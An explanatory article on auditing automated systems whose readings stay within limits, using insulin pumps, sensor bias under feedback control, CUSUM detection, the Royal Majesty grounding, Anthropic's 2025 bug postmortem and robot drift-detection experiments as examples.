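# Boundary auditing of automated systems: finding failures while every reading stays within limits

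## How automated systems are kept within limits

An automated system is a machine or program that measures something, uses the measurement to choose an action, and carries it out without waiting for a person. Examples include thermostats, autopilots and the software that approves card payments. The people responsible for these systems mostly keep them safe by setting limits. They pick a quantity that matters, such as a temperature or an error rate, decide how far it may go, and arrange for an alarm or a shutdown if it goes further.

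A limit protects people only while certain assumptions hold, such as that the instrument reads correctly and that the system's actions still have the effects they used to have. If one of these assumptions fails, every reading can stay within its limits while the system does damage. Boundary auditing means testing the assumptions themselves, whether or not a reading is near a limit. The phrase is not an established term, and the methods come from four older fields. Fault diagnosis, a branch of engineering, uses a machine's signals to work out whether a part has failed and which one. Drift detection comes from statistics and machine learning, and looks for changes over time in the data a model receives or in what those data predict. Data validation checks records before a program uses them, for example to confirm that no values are missing and that the units agree. Safety engineering studies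 how whole systems, including their operators, cause accidents and how to bring those systems to a safe state.

An automated insulin pump is a good worked example because the system is small, the manufacturer publishes its limits, and doctors and engineers know a lot about how it fails.

### The control loop

Nearly every automated system repeats the same cycle, which engineers call a control loop. It measures some quantity, estimates the state of the thing it controls, decides what to do and acts. The next measurement reflects the effect of that action.

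People with type 1 diabetes lack insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they have to supply it. Too little insulin lets glucose climb and can make the blood dangerously acidic, which is called diabetic ketoacidosis, while too much can lower glucose enough to cause a seizure or a coma. Automated insulin delivery systems date from 2016 and are the best available technology for regulating blood glucose, according to a position statement by the European and American diabetes associations, *Challenges in and opportunities for individualising diabetes technology* (Bruttomesso, Petrie and colleagues, 2026).

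A small probe under the skin measures glucose in the fluid between the cells rather than in the blood, so its readings lag behind blood glucose. The lag matters most when glucose changes quickly after a meal or during exercise, according to *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery*. An algorithm uses the readings to estimate the current level and where it is heading, most commonly 30 to 60 minutes ahead, according to *Automated insulin delivery in older adults with type 1 diabetes*. It then compares the estimate with a target. Medtronic's *MiniMed 780G System User Guide* gives that pump's default target as 100 mg/dL (milligrams of glucose per decilitre). The controller calculates the insulin dose from the gap between reading and target, how that gap has built up, and how fast glucose is changing, and it allows for insulin still working from earlier doses.

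The pump pushes rapid-acting insulin from a reservoir through a thin tube to a cannula, a short hollow tube that sits under the skin. *Diabetes and technology* also describes some models that attach directly to the skin and don't need the longer tube. The insulin lowers glucose over the next few hours, and the sensor measures the fall. Most systems readjust the dose about every five minutes. Users of nearly all these systems still have to enter what they eat, so the automation is only partial.

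Medtronic's diagram of the loop shows disturbances entering at two points. Meals, exercise, illness and a lost injection site affect the patient's glucose, while interfering substances and decaying sensor chemistry affect its measurement. The loop is designed to correct for disturbances like a meal, which raises glucose and therefore the reading, so the controller increases the dose. A decaying sensor is worse because the controller then responds to a reading that no longer matches the patient's glucose.

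### Limits, margins and alarms

An operating envelope is the range of conditions and values within which a system may run. For its 780G insulin pump, Medtronic restricts automatic dosing to people aged 7 or older who need between 8 and 250 units of insulin a day, allows the sensor only on the arm, and specifies an operating temperature of 5 to 37 °C for the pump. Some of these limits are numerical thresholds that a machine can check, but others, like the position of the sensor, depend on the user following the instructions.

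A limit is a set value of a measured quantity that triggers an alarm, a stop or a handover when crossed. The 780G insulin pump has all three kinds. It sounds an alarm when a glucose reading falls below 64 mg/dL, suspends delivery when the insulin delivered within an hour reaches a cap, and switches from automatic to manual mode after four hours of dosing without sensor readings.

An alarm, then, is a signal that calls a person to deal with a crossed limit or a detected fault. Medtronic reserves the word for conditions that need immediate attention and uses "alert" for those that may need it. The pump's ordinary warnings look like this:

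| Condition | Set value | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Low glucose reading | Below 64 mg/dL; the user cannot turn it off | Alarm |
| High glucose reading | 250 mg/dL or more for three hours | Alert |
| Lost sensor signal | No signal for 30 minutes | Alert |
| Blocked insulin flow | Blockage detected | Alarm |
| Low reservoir | 20 units left, unless the user changes it | Alert |
| Low battery | 10 hours of power or less | Alert |

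Somebody has to hear the low-glucose alarm and act on it, because the alarm does not stop the insulin itself. If nobody clears it within ten minutes, it can escalate to a siren.

Doctors more often quote the usual target range for glucose, 70 to 180 mg/dL, than any of these values. Medtronic designs the automatic mode around this range, which matches the clinical definition in the *Consensus statement on novel glucose-related metrics obtained through advanced medical devices*. The 2019 international recommendations, set out in *Time in range*, ask most patients to spend more than 70% of the time inside it, with less than 4% below 70 and less than 25% above 180. A pump that sounded an alarm whenever glucose was outside the range could therefore sound for nearly seven hours a day in a patient who meets all the goals. For this reason, the alarm limits are set further out, and the high limit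 takes effect only after three hours. For pregnant women with type 1 diabetes, the target range is 63 to 140 mg/dL.

The distance to a limit is the margin, and there are two versions of it. Write L for the low limit, r for the sensor's reading and x for the actual glucose level. Then

reported margin = r − L
true margin = x − L

With a limit of L = 64 mg/dL, a reading of r = 90 gives a reported margin of 26 mg/dL, and the alarm uses only r. If the patient's actual glucose is x = 70, the true margin is 6 mg/dL. The difference between the two margins, r − x, is the sensor's error of 20 mg/dL. L cancels in the subtraction, so changing the limit doesn't change the error.

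The last piece is the fallback, which can be a simpler system, an earlier version, a safe state or a person. It takes over when people or the system's own logic withdraw the automated system. The 780G falls back in two stages. When it cannot rely on the sensor, it delivers insulin at a fixed rate, based on the patient's recent history and low enough to limit the risk of low glucose. If the user has not supplied what is missing within four hours, the pump switches to manual mode and follows a schedule the user programmed earlier.

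### Monitoring and auditing

Monitoring is continuously watching a quantity and comparing it with its limit. Auditing is testing whether the quantity and its limit still mean what they did when the limit was set. An insulin pump monitors glucose by comparing each new sensor reading with a limit of 64 mg/dL. The user audits the pump by pricking a finger and testing the blood with a separate meter. This provides a reference measurement, which measures the same quantity by a method that does not share the sensor's faults.

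Monitoring takes little effort once it is in place, and it can run all day. An audit usually takes more (here, a drop of blood and a test strip), so people do it now and then, and somebody has to decide when. The 780G insulin pump has a few of these decisions built in. It prompts the user for a fingerstick reading if automatic dosing has run at its maximum rate for seven hours, or at its minimum rate for three to six hours. Both prompts depend on how long dosing has stayed at a limit, not on whether glucose has crossed one. Seven hours at the maximum rate is odd in itself. The sensor may be reading too high, the insulin may not be getting into the body, or the patient may be ill and need more of it. If the meter and the sensor disagree too widely on two readings in a row, the pump instructs the user to replace the sensor.

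These prompts are useful, but the ones tied to the dose wait for it to look strange first. A boundary audit does not wait. For the pump, it comes to five questions:

1. Is the reading right, or has the sensor drifted away from the glucose level that it stands for?
2. Is this still the setting that the makers built the system for, or has the user become pregnant, say, or started a new medicine?
3. Do the cues still predict the outcome, so that a given reading and trend lead to the glucose level that the algorithm expects half an hour later?
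4. Do the actions still work, so that a unit of insulin leaving the reservoir reaches the body and lowers glucose as much as it did before?
5. Can the system get back to safety, with a manual schedule that still suits the patient and somebody able to take charge?

### False alarms, missed faults and detection delay

Either kind of check can raise a false alarm, miss a real problem, or raise the alarm too late to help. Suppose a clinic follows 100 pumps for 30 days (3,000 pump-days), and tubes block 20 times. The blockage detectors raise 50 alarms, 18 for real blockages and 32 while the tube is clear.

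The detector missed 2 of the 20 faults, or 10%. Its false alarm rate, the number of false alarms per period of fault-free running, is 32 in roughly 3,000 pump-days, or about one per pump every three months. Detection delay is the time between the start of a fault and the alarm. Suppose it averages three hours over the 18 blockages the detector caught.

Now suppose an engineer makes the detector more sensitive. It catches 19 of the 20 blockages and takes only an hour and a half on average to detect them, but the false alarms go from 32 to 120. Each pump now gives a false alarm every 25 days, and about six alarms in seven are false. With the same signal, the engineer can reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other, so reducing both requires a better signal.

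False alarms do harm because people stop paying attention to alarms. *How to Beat Alarm Burnout*, a page by the insulin pump maker Tandem Diabetes Care, warns that users who get too many notifications become more likely to ignore or silence them, including the alert that no insulin is flowing.

The same exchange shows up in Medtronic's performance data, in tables that still carry a draft mark. With a low alert set at 70 mg/dL, adults whose device sounded only when the reading crossed that value had 14.1% false alerts and 12.7% missed lows. Adding alerts that predict a crossing in advance cut the missed lows to 4.7% and raised the false alerts to 27.6%. For the fixed alarm at 64 mg/dL, the device missed about a quarter of lows in adults and children alike, while the false share was 17.0% in adults and 40.8% in those aged 7 to 17. (All these figures count a match within 30 minutes.)

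Medtronic's "false alert rate" is the share of alerts that were wrong, not the number of false alarms per period of normal running. The first detector in the invented clinic bothers each user only about four times a year, even though 64% of its alerts (32 of 50) are false. Anyone comparing two alarms needs to know which figure each maker has given.

A delayed alarm matters most when harm comes quickly. The case report *Infusion‐Site MSSA as the Source of Confirmed Toxic Shock Syndrome* explains that insulin pumps use only rapid-acting insulin, so a patient whose supply stops has no slower insulin in reserve, and a kinked tube or blocked cannula can lead to ketoacidosis within hours. The 780G's blockage alarm also takes hours. At a steady 1 unit an hour, it sounds an average of 3 hours and 21 minutes after the flow stops, and in the slowest of Medtronic's tests it took 4 hours and 21 minutes.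 The delay appears to occur because pressure has to build up behind the blockage, which takes roughly three units of undelivered insulin. A large mealtime dose triggers the alarm in about two minutes. At 0.025 units an hour, the slowest rate Medtronic lists, the average is 181 hours, more than a week, so a user who changes the tubing every three days would have thrown away the blocked set before the alarm sounded.

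## Why a reading within limits can hide a failure

Because an alarm uses only the reading, a sensor's error can hide a crossed limit. Write x for the true value as before, y for the reading (r will stand for a controller's target from here on) and b for the sensor's bias, the amount by which it reads too high or too low. Then y = x + b, and for an upper limit L,

reported margin = L − y = (L − x) − b = true margin − b

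When a sensor reads low, b is negative and the reported margin is larger than the true one. For example, suppose the limit is the top of the usual glucose range, L = 180 mg/dL, and a patient's true glucose is 230 mg/dL. A sensor that reads 60 mg/dL too low displays 170 mg/dL, so the reported margin is 10 mg/dL when the true margin is −50 mg/dL.

This sensor hides every true value above 180 and up to 240. The bias has in effect moved the limit from L to L − b without anyone changing a setting.

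A sensor that reads too high can hide a failure at a lower limit. *Continuous Glucose Monitoring in Glycogen Storage Diseases* reviews the use of glucose sensors in people with inherited disorders of glucose storage. In adults with one of these disorders, the sensors read 15.3 mg/dL too high on average, and 19.5 mg/dL too high when glucose was low. If a pump's sensor read 19.5 mg/dL too high and its alarm was set at 64 mg/dL, true glucose would have to fall below 44.5 mg/dL before the alarm sounded.

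Abbott recalled some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors because they gave readings below the user's true glucose level. By 7 January 2026 the company had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the fault, according to the US Food and Drug Administration's notice *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*. The count alone does not establish that the sensor caused each injury, but a user who believes a false low reading may eat sugar or skip insulin, and both raise glucose further.

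### How feedback hides the fault

An automatic controller can make the same mistake as that user. According to *A Review of Safety and Design Requirements of the Artificial Pancreas*, sensors that read low raise the risk of high glucose because the controller then gives the wrong dose. The controller also removes the most visible sign of a problem.

Suppose the controller aims for a reading of r = 110 mg/dL, and the true glucose is 110 as well. The sensor then develops a bias of b = −40. At first the display drops to 70, which the user might notice. The controller responds to the low reading by cutting the insulin, glucose climbs, and the correction stops only when the display is back at 110. At that point y = r, so

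x = r − b = 110 − (−40) = 150

The display shows exactly the target while the patient's glucose is 150, and no alarm sounds. If the bias grew slowly to −90, the true glucose would rise to 200 and the display would still show 110. (A real trace would be messier, because meals keep disturbing it and a pump cannot deliver less than no insulin.)

The fault does show up in the dose, because the pump now delivers less insulin than it would with a working sensor. The 780G pump's prompt for a fingerstick test after several hours at the minimum rate can catch this kind of reduction.

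The same thing happens in industrial control. In *Model-Free Detection and Accommodation of Sensor Faults for a PEM Electrolyzer* (2026), Ait Ziane, Zasadzinski and colleagues simulated a device that uses electric current to split water and make hydrogen. The amount of hydrogen depends on the current, so the controller holds the measured current at a target. Thirty seconds into one run, they made the sensor read 2 amperes too high. Without correction, the measured current followed the target but the true current did not, so the device would make less hydrogen than its operators believed. Feedback generally weakens the effect of a fault, so faults are harder to detect in a closed loop, according to *Formally expressing the semantics of observer-based fault detection software* (2013).

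A limit can also fail while the sensor is accurate. Engineers may have set it for other conditions. For example, a glucose reading of 160 is inside the usual range but above the ceiling of 140 for pregnant women with type 1 diabetes. The measured signal may no longer indicate harm, as when thieves learn to make purchases that a fraud score rates as ordinary. The action may no longer correct the problem, as when insulin leaks out beside the cannula, and a controller that delivers more insulin can hide the leak for a while. Or there may no longer be a fallback, because the person who was supposed to take over has left. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and other machines that act physically, similarly lists drifting sensors, out-of-date estimates and weakened actuators (the parts that move things) as problems that can each invalidate the assumptions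 behind an action.

### Why outcomes can look normal until late

A simulation in *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents* (Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues, 2023) suggests that an alarm on outcomes could go off late, even if every serious fault eventually affects outcomes.

A simple agent moves across a plane at constant speed, burning fuel, and dies when the fuel runs out. It detects food up to 4 units away, turns towards it, travels in a straight line and collects the food once within 1 unit of it. The researchers added random errors to the direction in which the agent set off, up to some maximum on either side. They ran 10,000 agents at each of 200 noise levels.

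Average lifetime barely changed as the errors grew, until they reached a critical size, and then it fell steeply. The critical size follows from geometry. An agent that sets off at an angle θ to food 4 units away passes it at a distance of 4 sin θ, and collects it if that distance is 1 or less. The largest harmless error therefore satisfies

sin θ = 1/4, which gives θ ≈ 14.5°

An agent that is 10° off passes within 0.7 units of the food and travels only about 7% farther than it would with a perfect sensor. At 20° off, it passes 1.4 units away and misses. The threshold did not change when Sowinski and colleagues varied the agent's speed and tried three other ways of searching for food. Below the threshold, a typical agent lived about 15 times as long as a full tank of fuel lasts. Their formula gives a lifetime of less than one tank for an agent whose sensor provides no information about direction,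 at the speed used in the main runs.

An alarm set on lifetime gives no warning as the sensor gets worse, because lifetimes barely change as its errors in direction grow to 14°. By then, almost all the margin for further error is gone. Once lifetimes fall, agents are already starving. Measuring the errors themselves would reveal the decline much earlier.

Errors below the 14.5° threshold did almost no damage, so replacing every slightly noisy sensor would waste effort. An auditor needs to know how close the errors have come to that threshold.

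Each run used a fixed noise level, so the simulation compares agents with better and worse sensors rather than following one sensor as it wears out. The sharp edge also depends on the agent's reach, which absorbs small errors completely. Many real systems probably decline more gradually.

### Three bugs at Anthropic

Software can have slack of this kind too. In August and September 2025, three bugs lowered the quality of answers from Claude, Anthropic's family of language models, and the company's evaluations did not detect the decline. The figures below come from Anthropic's own account, *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025).

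On 5 August, some requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4 started going to the wrong servers, which were configured for an upcoming version that accepts much longer inputs, and the answers got worse. At first, about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. On 29 August, a routine change to how the company spread traffic across its servers raised the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.

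Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users had a run of bad answers while others noticed nothing. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted. Misrouting was much rarer on other companies' clouds, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and staying below 0.0004% of requests on Google's. Engineers deployed a fix on 4 September, 30 days after the bug began, and it reached all of Anthropic's own platform by 16 September.

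On 25 August a separate mistake, a wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips, began to corrupt some answers. It occasionally gave a high probability to text that didn't belong in the reply, so a user who asked a question in English might see a Thai word in the middle of the answer. The fault affected two larger models, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, until 28 August, and Sonnet 4 until engineers reversed the change on 2 September.

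A workaround masked the remaining bug for eight months, much as a controller masks a sensor's bias. A language model writes by computing a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word) and choosing among the most likely. In December 2024, engineers found that the TPU servers sometimes dropped the most likely token, and they added the workaround. In late August 2025, they rewrote the code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause. This exposed the bug, a deeper fault in a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Engineers reversed the change for one model on 4 September and for another on 12 September.

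Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not tell their complaints from normal variation in feedback and opened an investigation only late in the month. It posted a notice of the investigation, *Model output quality* (2025), on its status site on 9 September, after engineers had fixed two of the problems.

Anthropic said its evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake, so a test that scores only the final result can give a normal score. The evaluations were also noisy, and Anthropic admitted relying on them too heavily. Each bug caused different symptoms on different hardware, so the complaints did not point to one cause. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

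An average can easily hide a small share of bad answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a test has 1,000 questions and the model normally gets 80% of them right, but only 60% when a request goes to the wrong server. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the expected score falls from 80% to 79.84%, while chance alone typically moves the score by about 1.3 percentage points. Reducing that variation to half the size of the drop would take about 250,000 questions. If 16% were misrouted, the score would fall by 3.2 points, which might be just large enough to notice in a single run.

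A test score can reflect misrouting only if the test questions travel the same route as users' requests. If engineers run the test on separate, correctly configured servers, misrouting cannot affect the score. Anthropic has promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems to catch errors like this one, which suggests that the tests' route was part of the problem.

The company lists performance metrics among its usual checks but does not explain why they did not reveal the bugs. This is probably because a server can return a bad answer promptly and without an error code, so response times and failure counts may not change. Engineers have since developed evaluations that distinguish working versions from broken ones more reliably, and added a test for out-of-place characters.

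A similar episode followed in the spring of 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company made three changes to its programming tool between 4 March and 16 April. It lowered the default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, and told the model to keep its replies short. At first, neither staff use nor evaluations reproduced the problems users reported. The instruction to keep replies short had passed several weeks of internal testing, but when engineers later ran a broader set of evaluations, one showed a 3% drop. In both years, user reports helped engineers find the faults because, although slow and hard to interpret, they did not depend on the company's own tests.

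### Does an audit only add more limits?

An audit needs its own limits too. For example, someone has to decide how far a glucose sensor may differ from a fingerstick test before the user replaces it. If limits can fail without anyone noticing, adding more of them seems to repeat the problem.

The objection is right that audits use thresholds, but it overlooks what they apply to. Let z = x + e be a reference measurement with an error e of its own. Subtracting it from the sensor's reading gives

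y − z = (x + b) − (x + e) = b − e

The true value x cancels, so the difference between the meter and sensor readings responds to the sensor's bias at any glucose level. In the feedback example, the display showed 110 and the true glucose was 150. A meter that reads 5 too high would show 155, and a gap of 45 mg/dL is easy to notice. But the controller brings the sensor reading back to 110 whether the bias is zero or −40, so adding more limits on that reading would not help an engineer detect the bias.

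The second measurement can be indirect. In the electrolyser that Ait Ziane and colleagues simulated, holding a given current at a given supply voltage requires a known control input. Their method compares the sensor's reading with the current implied by the control input, and the difference is called a residual. They set its threshold to detect sensor faults of 0.5 amperes or more. In both test cases, the residual crossed the threshold almost as soon as the fault began, even though the reading stayed on target. The controller could then subtract the estimated fault from the reading and bring the true current back to its target. They have not yet tried the method on a physical test bench.

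The objection is partly right, because the audit's own inputs can be wrong. Ait Ziane and colleagues treat the supply voltage as known, so a faulty voltage reading would corrupt their residual. In the worst case, the reference measurement has the same error as the sensor (e = b), and y − z stays at zero however large the bias becomes.

This happened on the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which left Bermuda for Boston on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people on board. The ship's autopilot steered by a GPS receiver. According to *Safety Recommendation* (1995), a letter from the US National Transportation Safety Board, the autopilot also calculated the ship's position by dead reckoning, which means starting from a known point and adding up speed and heading. An alarm would sound if this position differed from the GPS position by more than 200 metres.

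The NTSB later found that the connection to the GPS antenna had failed about 52 minutes into the voyage. The receiver then calculated its position by dead reckoning, as the autopilot did, from the same compass and speed data. The two positions now agreed almost perfectly, but neither allowed for wind or current. The ship drifted more than 17 miles off course and ran aground near Nantucket the following evening. Nobody was hurt, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million, according to the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty*.

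The crew had better evidence on the bridge. The GPS receiver had marked its position data as invalid, but the autopilot's software did not check the mark. A second receiver used Loran-C, a land-based radio navigation system, and showed the correct position when the officers looked at it after the grounding. The NTSB also noted that the crew could have used a depth alarm, since the water had been abnormally shallow for three hours.

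Even the human check depended on the GPS. When the captain asked whether the officer on watch had seen a certain buoy, the officer said yes. He later testified that he had not seen it, and had said yes partly because the GPS showed the ship on track. The captain took the answer as confirmation of the ship's position, although it was based partly on the same faulty receiver.

A fingerstick meter can be wrong, and so can the laboratory test used to check it. The chain of checks can't go on forever, so it has to end in some evidence whose errors have a different cause from the errors under investigation. Having several instruments does not guarantee this, because redundant parts may share calibration, software or power, as *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out. An auditor therefore has to trace where each instrument gets its inputs.

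### Would wider margins be enough?

Engineers can handle measurement error more simply by setting the alarm below the limit. If the sensor never reads low by more than m, an alarm that sounds when the reading passes L − m will catch any true value above the limit L. For example, if the limit is 180 mg/dL and the sensor is never off by more than 20 mg/dL, an alarm at 160 mg/dL is enough.

A wider margin only delays the problem when an error keeps growing. If a sensor reads 5 mg/dL lower each day, a margin of 20 mg/dL covers the error for four days and a margin of 40 mg/dL for eight.

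Margins also help less when a controller regulates the reading. If it holds the reading at 110, an alarm set at 160 is no more likely to sound than one set at 180. The designer could lower the controller's target instead, but a patient with an accurate sensor would then run closer to dangerously low glucose. A margin of 40 at each end of the usual range of 70 to 180 would leave only 110 to 140, and patients could hardly stay within that.

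On the Royal Majesty, the crew could have set the position alarm to sound when the two positions it compared differed by 10 metres instead of 200. That would probably have changed nothing, because both positions came from the same inputs.

Margins work better with an audit. Suppose the user compares the sensor with a meter every three days and replaces it if the two differ by more than 10 mg/dL. If the meter is accurate to within 5, a sensor that passes is off by at most 15. If the sensor never drifts by more than 5 a day, its error can grow by another 15 before the next comparison. A margin of 30 covers both, so the alarm should be set at a reading of 150. With a daily comparison, a margin of 20 would be enough.

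The calculation assumes that a sensor drifts by at most 5 mg/dL a day, and that figure has to come from evidence about real sensors. It also leaves out sudden failures. An hour after passing its check, a sensor can jump by 60 mg/dL and then give false readings for nearly three days, until the next comparison.

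## Checking the data and the sensors

A sensor that jumps by 60 mg/dL in an hour needs a different check from one that drifts by 5 a day, so an auditor has to know how readings can go wrong. As before, x is the true value and y is the reading. A bias adds the same error at every level, so y = x + b. Slow drift adds an error that grows by c units a day, so after t days y = x + ct. A scale error multiplies the value, y = ax, so a sensor with a = 1.1 reads 8 too high at 80 and 20 too high at 200. Noise is a random error that differs from one reading to the next. A stuck sensor repeats one value even when x changes, and a delayed sensor gives the value from a time d earlier, y(t) = x(t − d).

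Data pipelines, the chains of programs that collect, convert and pass on records, have the same kinds of faults. A program may store a missing value as 0 or −999. A supplier may switch from kilograms to pounds. A feed may go stale, meaning it keeps supplying the last record after updates have stopped.

The simplest test is a range check, which accepts only values between a plausible minimum and maximum. For example, a program might accept glucose readings from 40 to 400 mg/dL.

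| Fault in a sensor | Counterpart in a data pipeline | Does a range check catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | A wrong time zone shifts every timestamp by an hour | Only if the error pushes a value out of range |
| Slow drift | A logging fault loses a few more records each week | Late or never |
| Scale error | Changed units | Only if the two units give very different numbers |
| Noise | Typing errors | Only the extreme values |
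| Sticking | Stale feed | Not if the stuck value is a normal one |
| Delay | Late records end up in the wrong hour | No |
| Lost signal | Missing value stored as a number | Yes for −999; for 0 only where zero is impossible |

British clinics measure glucose in millimoles per litre, so a reading of 110 mg/dL would be recorded as 6.1, which the range check would reject. But if a 70 kg patient's weight is entered in pounds, the result is 154, which is also a plausible weight in kilograms. A program that calculates doses by weight would then treat the patient as more than twice as heavy. A missing insulin dose stored as zero is just as hard to detect, because zero is an ordinary dose. To catch faults like these, the auditor has to compare the reading with something else.

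### Comparison with a reference measurement

The most direct check is to compare the sensor with a second instrument, such as a fingerstick meter. The user takes both readings at the same time and checks whether they differ by more than the instruments' normal errors can explain. The result depends on when and how often the user compares them, and on the level being measured.

The timing matters because the sensor lags behind blood glucose. If glucose is rising by 2 mg/dL a minute and the sensor is 10 minutes behind, it reads 20 mg/dL too low even though it is working properly. The user should therefore compare the sensor reading with blood glucose when glucose is steady.

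A single comparison can't separate a bias from a scale error. If a sensor reads 88 when the true level is 80, it could have a constant bias of 8 or be reading 10% too high. At a true level of 200, the bias would give a reading of 208 and the scale error a reading of 220, so you need comparisons at two levels to tell them apart.

Repeating the comparison reduces the effect of noise. Suppose the sensor's random errors have a standard deviation of 10 mg/dL and the meter's have a standard deviation of 5. The difference between their readings then has a standard deviation of √(10² + 5²), or about 11, so a real bias of 15 could easily be mistaken for chance. Averaging four separate comparisons halves that standard deviation to about 5.6, which makes a bias of 15 unlikely to be mistaken for chance.

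Abbott designed the FreeStyle Libre 3 glucose sensor to make most of these comparisons unnecessary. According to the FDA, the sensor is meant to replace blood glucose testing for treatment decisions. The recalled sensors described earlier read too low, and the FDA warned that low readings over an extended period could lead to wrong treatment decisions. In its notice, the FDA gives only examples of decisions by patients and does not attribute any of the 860 serious injuries or seven deaths to automated pumps.

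Low readings are common in diabetes, so users could hardly recognise a faulty sensor by its numbers. Abbott wrote to customers on 24 November 2025 and asked them to check their sensor's serial number on a website. This worked because the fault affected only certain lots. The FDA put the recall in its most serious class on 4 February 2026.

According to the notice, patients should also use a blood glucose meter when the readings don't match their symptoms or expectations. The Libre 3's handheld reader has one built in. But moderately high glucose often causes no obvious symptoms, so a user whose sensor reads somewhat low may have no reason to check. Comparing the sensor with a meter on a fixed schedule doesn't depend on the user noticing a problem.

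### Residuals and the CUSUM

Few people would prick a finger every five minutes, but a computer can make a prediction that often. Subtracting the prediction from the reading gives a residual, as in the electrolyser simulation:

e = y − ŷ

To use residuals, an engineer builds a model that predicts the reading, for example from recent meals, insulin and exercise. The engineer then records the residuals while the sensor is known to be working, to learn their usual average and spread. After that, a program calculates the residual for each new reading and looks for a change.

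An alarm on single residuals misses small biases, because its limit has to be wide enough to let ordinary noise through. A bias of 6 is hard to see in noise with a standard deviation of 5, but it pushes every residual the same way, so the errors add up. The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, keeps a running total:

S₀ = 0
Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + eₜ − k)
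alarm when Sₜ > h

Subtracting the allowance k from each residual tends to bring the total back to zero while the sensor works. Engineers often set k at half the size of the bias they want to detect. The threshold h determines how much evidence triggers the alarm. A second total, with the sign of e reversed, detects a sensor that reads too low.

Suppose the residuals normally average zero, with k = 3 and h = 20, and that a bias of 6 begins at the fifth reading:

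| Reading | Residual e | e − k | Total S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | −4 | −7 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | −1 | −4 | 0 |
| 5 (bias begins) | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| 7 | 10 | 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 5 | 2 | 14 |
| 9 | 9 | 6 | 20 |
| 10 | 4 | 1 | 21 (alarm) |

The alarm sounds on the sixth reading after the fault begins, or about half an hour at one reading every five minutes. No single residual goes above 10, so an alarm set at three standard deviations, or 15, would not sound. For a steady bias b larger than k, the delay is roughly h/(b − k) readings, here 20/3, or about seven. A bias smaller than k adds less than the allowance subtracts, so the test may not detect it for a very long time. Lowering k or h detects smaller faults sooner but produces more false alarms.

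The test also depends on where the prediction comes from. Suppose a model predicts each reading from the previous one. The patient's glucose rises from 100 to 102, while a sensor with a bias of 30 reads 130 and then 132. The model starts from 130, adds the expected rise of 2, and predicts 132. The residual is zero, because the bias is in both the reading and the prediction. A drift of 5 mg/dL a day is nearly as hard to see, since it adds less than 0.02 between one reading and the next. The model needs inputs that do not come from the sensor, like the electrolyser's control input. (Even then, a large residual may mean that the patient has changed and the sensor is fine.)

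### The Boiling Frog experiments

Hong (2026), in *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, tested how slow a drift has to be before a system that checks its own predictions misses it. The tests used four simulated walking robots: the two-legged runner HalfCheetah, the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker2d and the four-legged Ant.

Hong trained a controller for each robot, and then a separate neural network, called a world model, to predict the robot's next observation from its current observation and action. The prediction error is the squared distance between the predicted observation and the actual one. Each run lasted 1,000 steps, and after the first 300 Hong added an error to the robot's observations of its own velocity. In some runs this error grew linearly, reaching ε·t after t steps, with 16 values of ε between 0.0001 and 0.5. In others it rose and fell around zero every 100 steps and never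 exceeded ε.

Three kinds of detector monitored the prediction error. The first smoothed it and checked for values far above the clean baseline, the second checked for a rise in its variance, and the third compared recent errors directly with the highest 1% or 5% of baseline errors. Hong ran 80 episodes for every condition, and the main experiment with linear drift covered 576 conditions, or 46,080 episodes.

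The detectors almost never noticed the linear drift when ε was below a certain threshold, and almost always noticed it when ε was a little above. This threshold depended on the detector's settings. In HalfCheetah, it ranged from about 0.0003 to 0.004 for the first kind of detector alone.

Making the world model more accurate did not improve the monitor. Hong compared small, medium and large networks, and in HalfCheetah the normal prediction error fell from 0.254 to 0.145 as the network grew, while the threshold hardly moved. The first detector divides each error by the usual spread of errors, and a better model shrinks both. Among the robots, Hopper had the smallest normal prediction error but the highest threshold. Engineers therefore have to test a monitor by injecting known errors and seeing which ones it catches, because they can't judge it by its model's accuracy.

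Hopper also tended to fall before any alarm. At ε = 0.05 it fell on average 25 steps after the drift began, while the detectors needed about 50 steps of data, and none of them fired. Hong calls this "collapse before awareness". The drift clearly sped up the falls, but Hopper is weak evidence for the pattern because it fell in about half the episodes even with almost no drift.

The detectors had a different problem on Walker2d, where they raised false alarms in 12% to 44% of episodes with practically no drift. At a moderate drift, none of them did much better than chance. After subtracting the false alarms, Hong found that all the settings gave roughly the same threshold, about 0.002. The corrected result is useful for understanding the robot, but someone running the monitor would still get the false alarms.

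None of the detectors flagged the periodic drift in any robot at any strength. Hong attributes this to positive and negative errors cancelling over a cycle. That explanation seems incomplete, because the prediction error is squared and so can't be negative. The third detector also compares errors with the baseline without averaging over a cycle, so it should be able to respond when the drift peaks.

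The two kinds of drift also differ in size. After 700 steps, linear drift has reached 700ε, while periodic drift never exceeds ε. Hong reports that at ε = 0.01, linear drift raised the power of the prediction-error signal to 201.6 times its normal level, while periodic drift left it at 0.8 times. But by the end of the run, the linear error was 7 and the periodic error was at most 0.01. Size may not fully explain why linear drift was easier to detect, however. In Ant, the most sensitive settings detected linear drift at an ε of about 0.0001, which adds up to only 0.07 by the end of the run, but missed a periodic error that peaked at 0.5.

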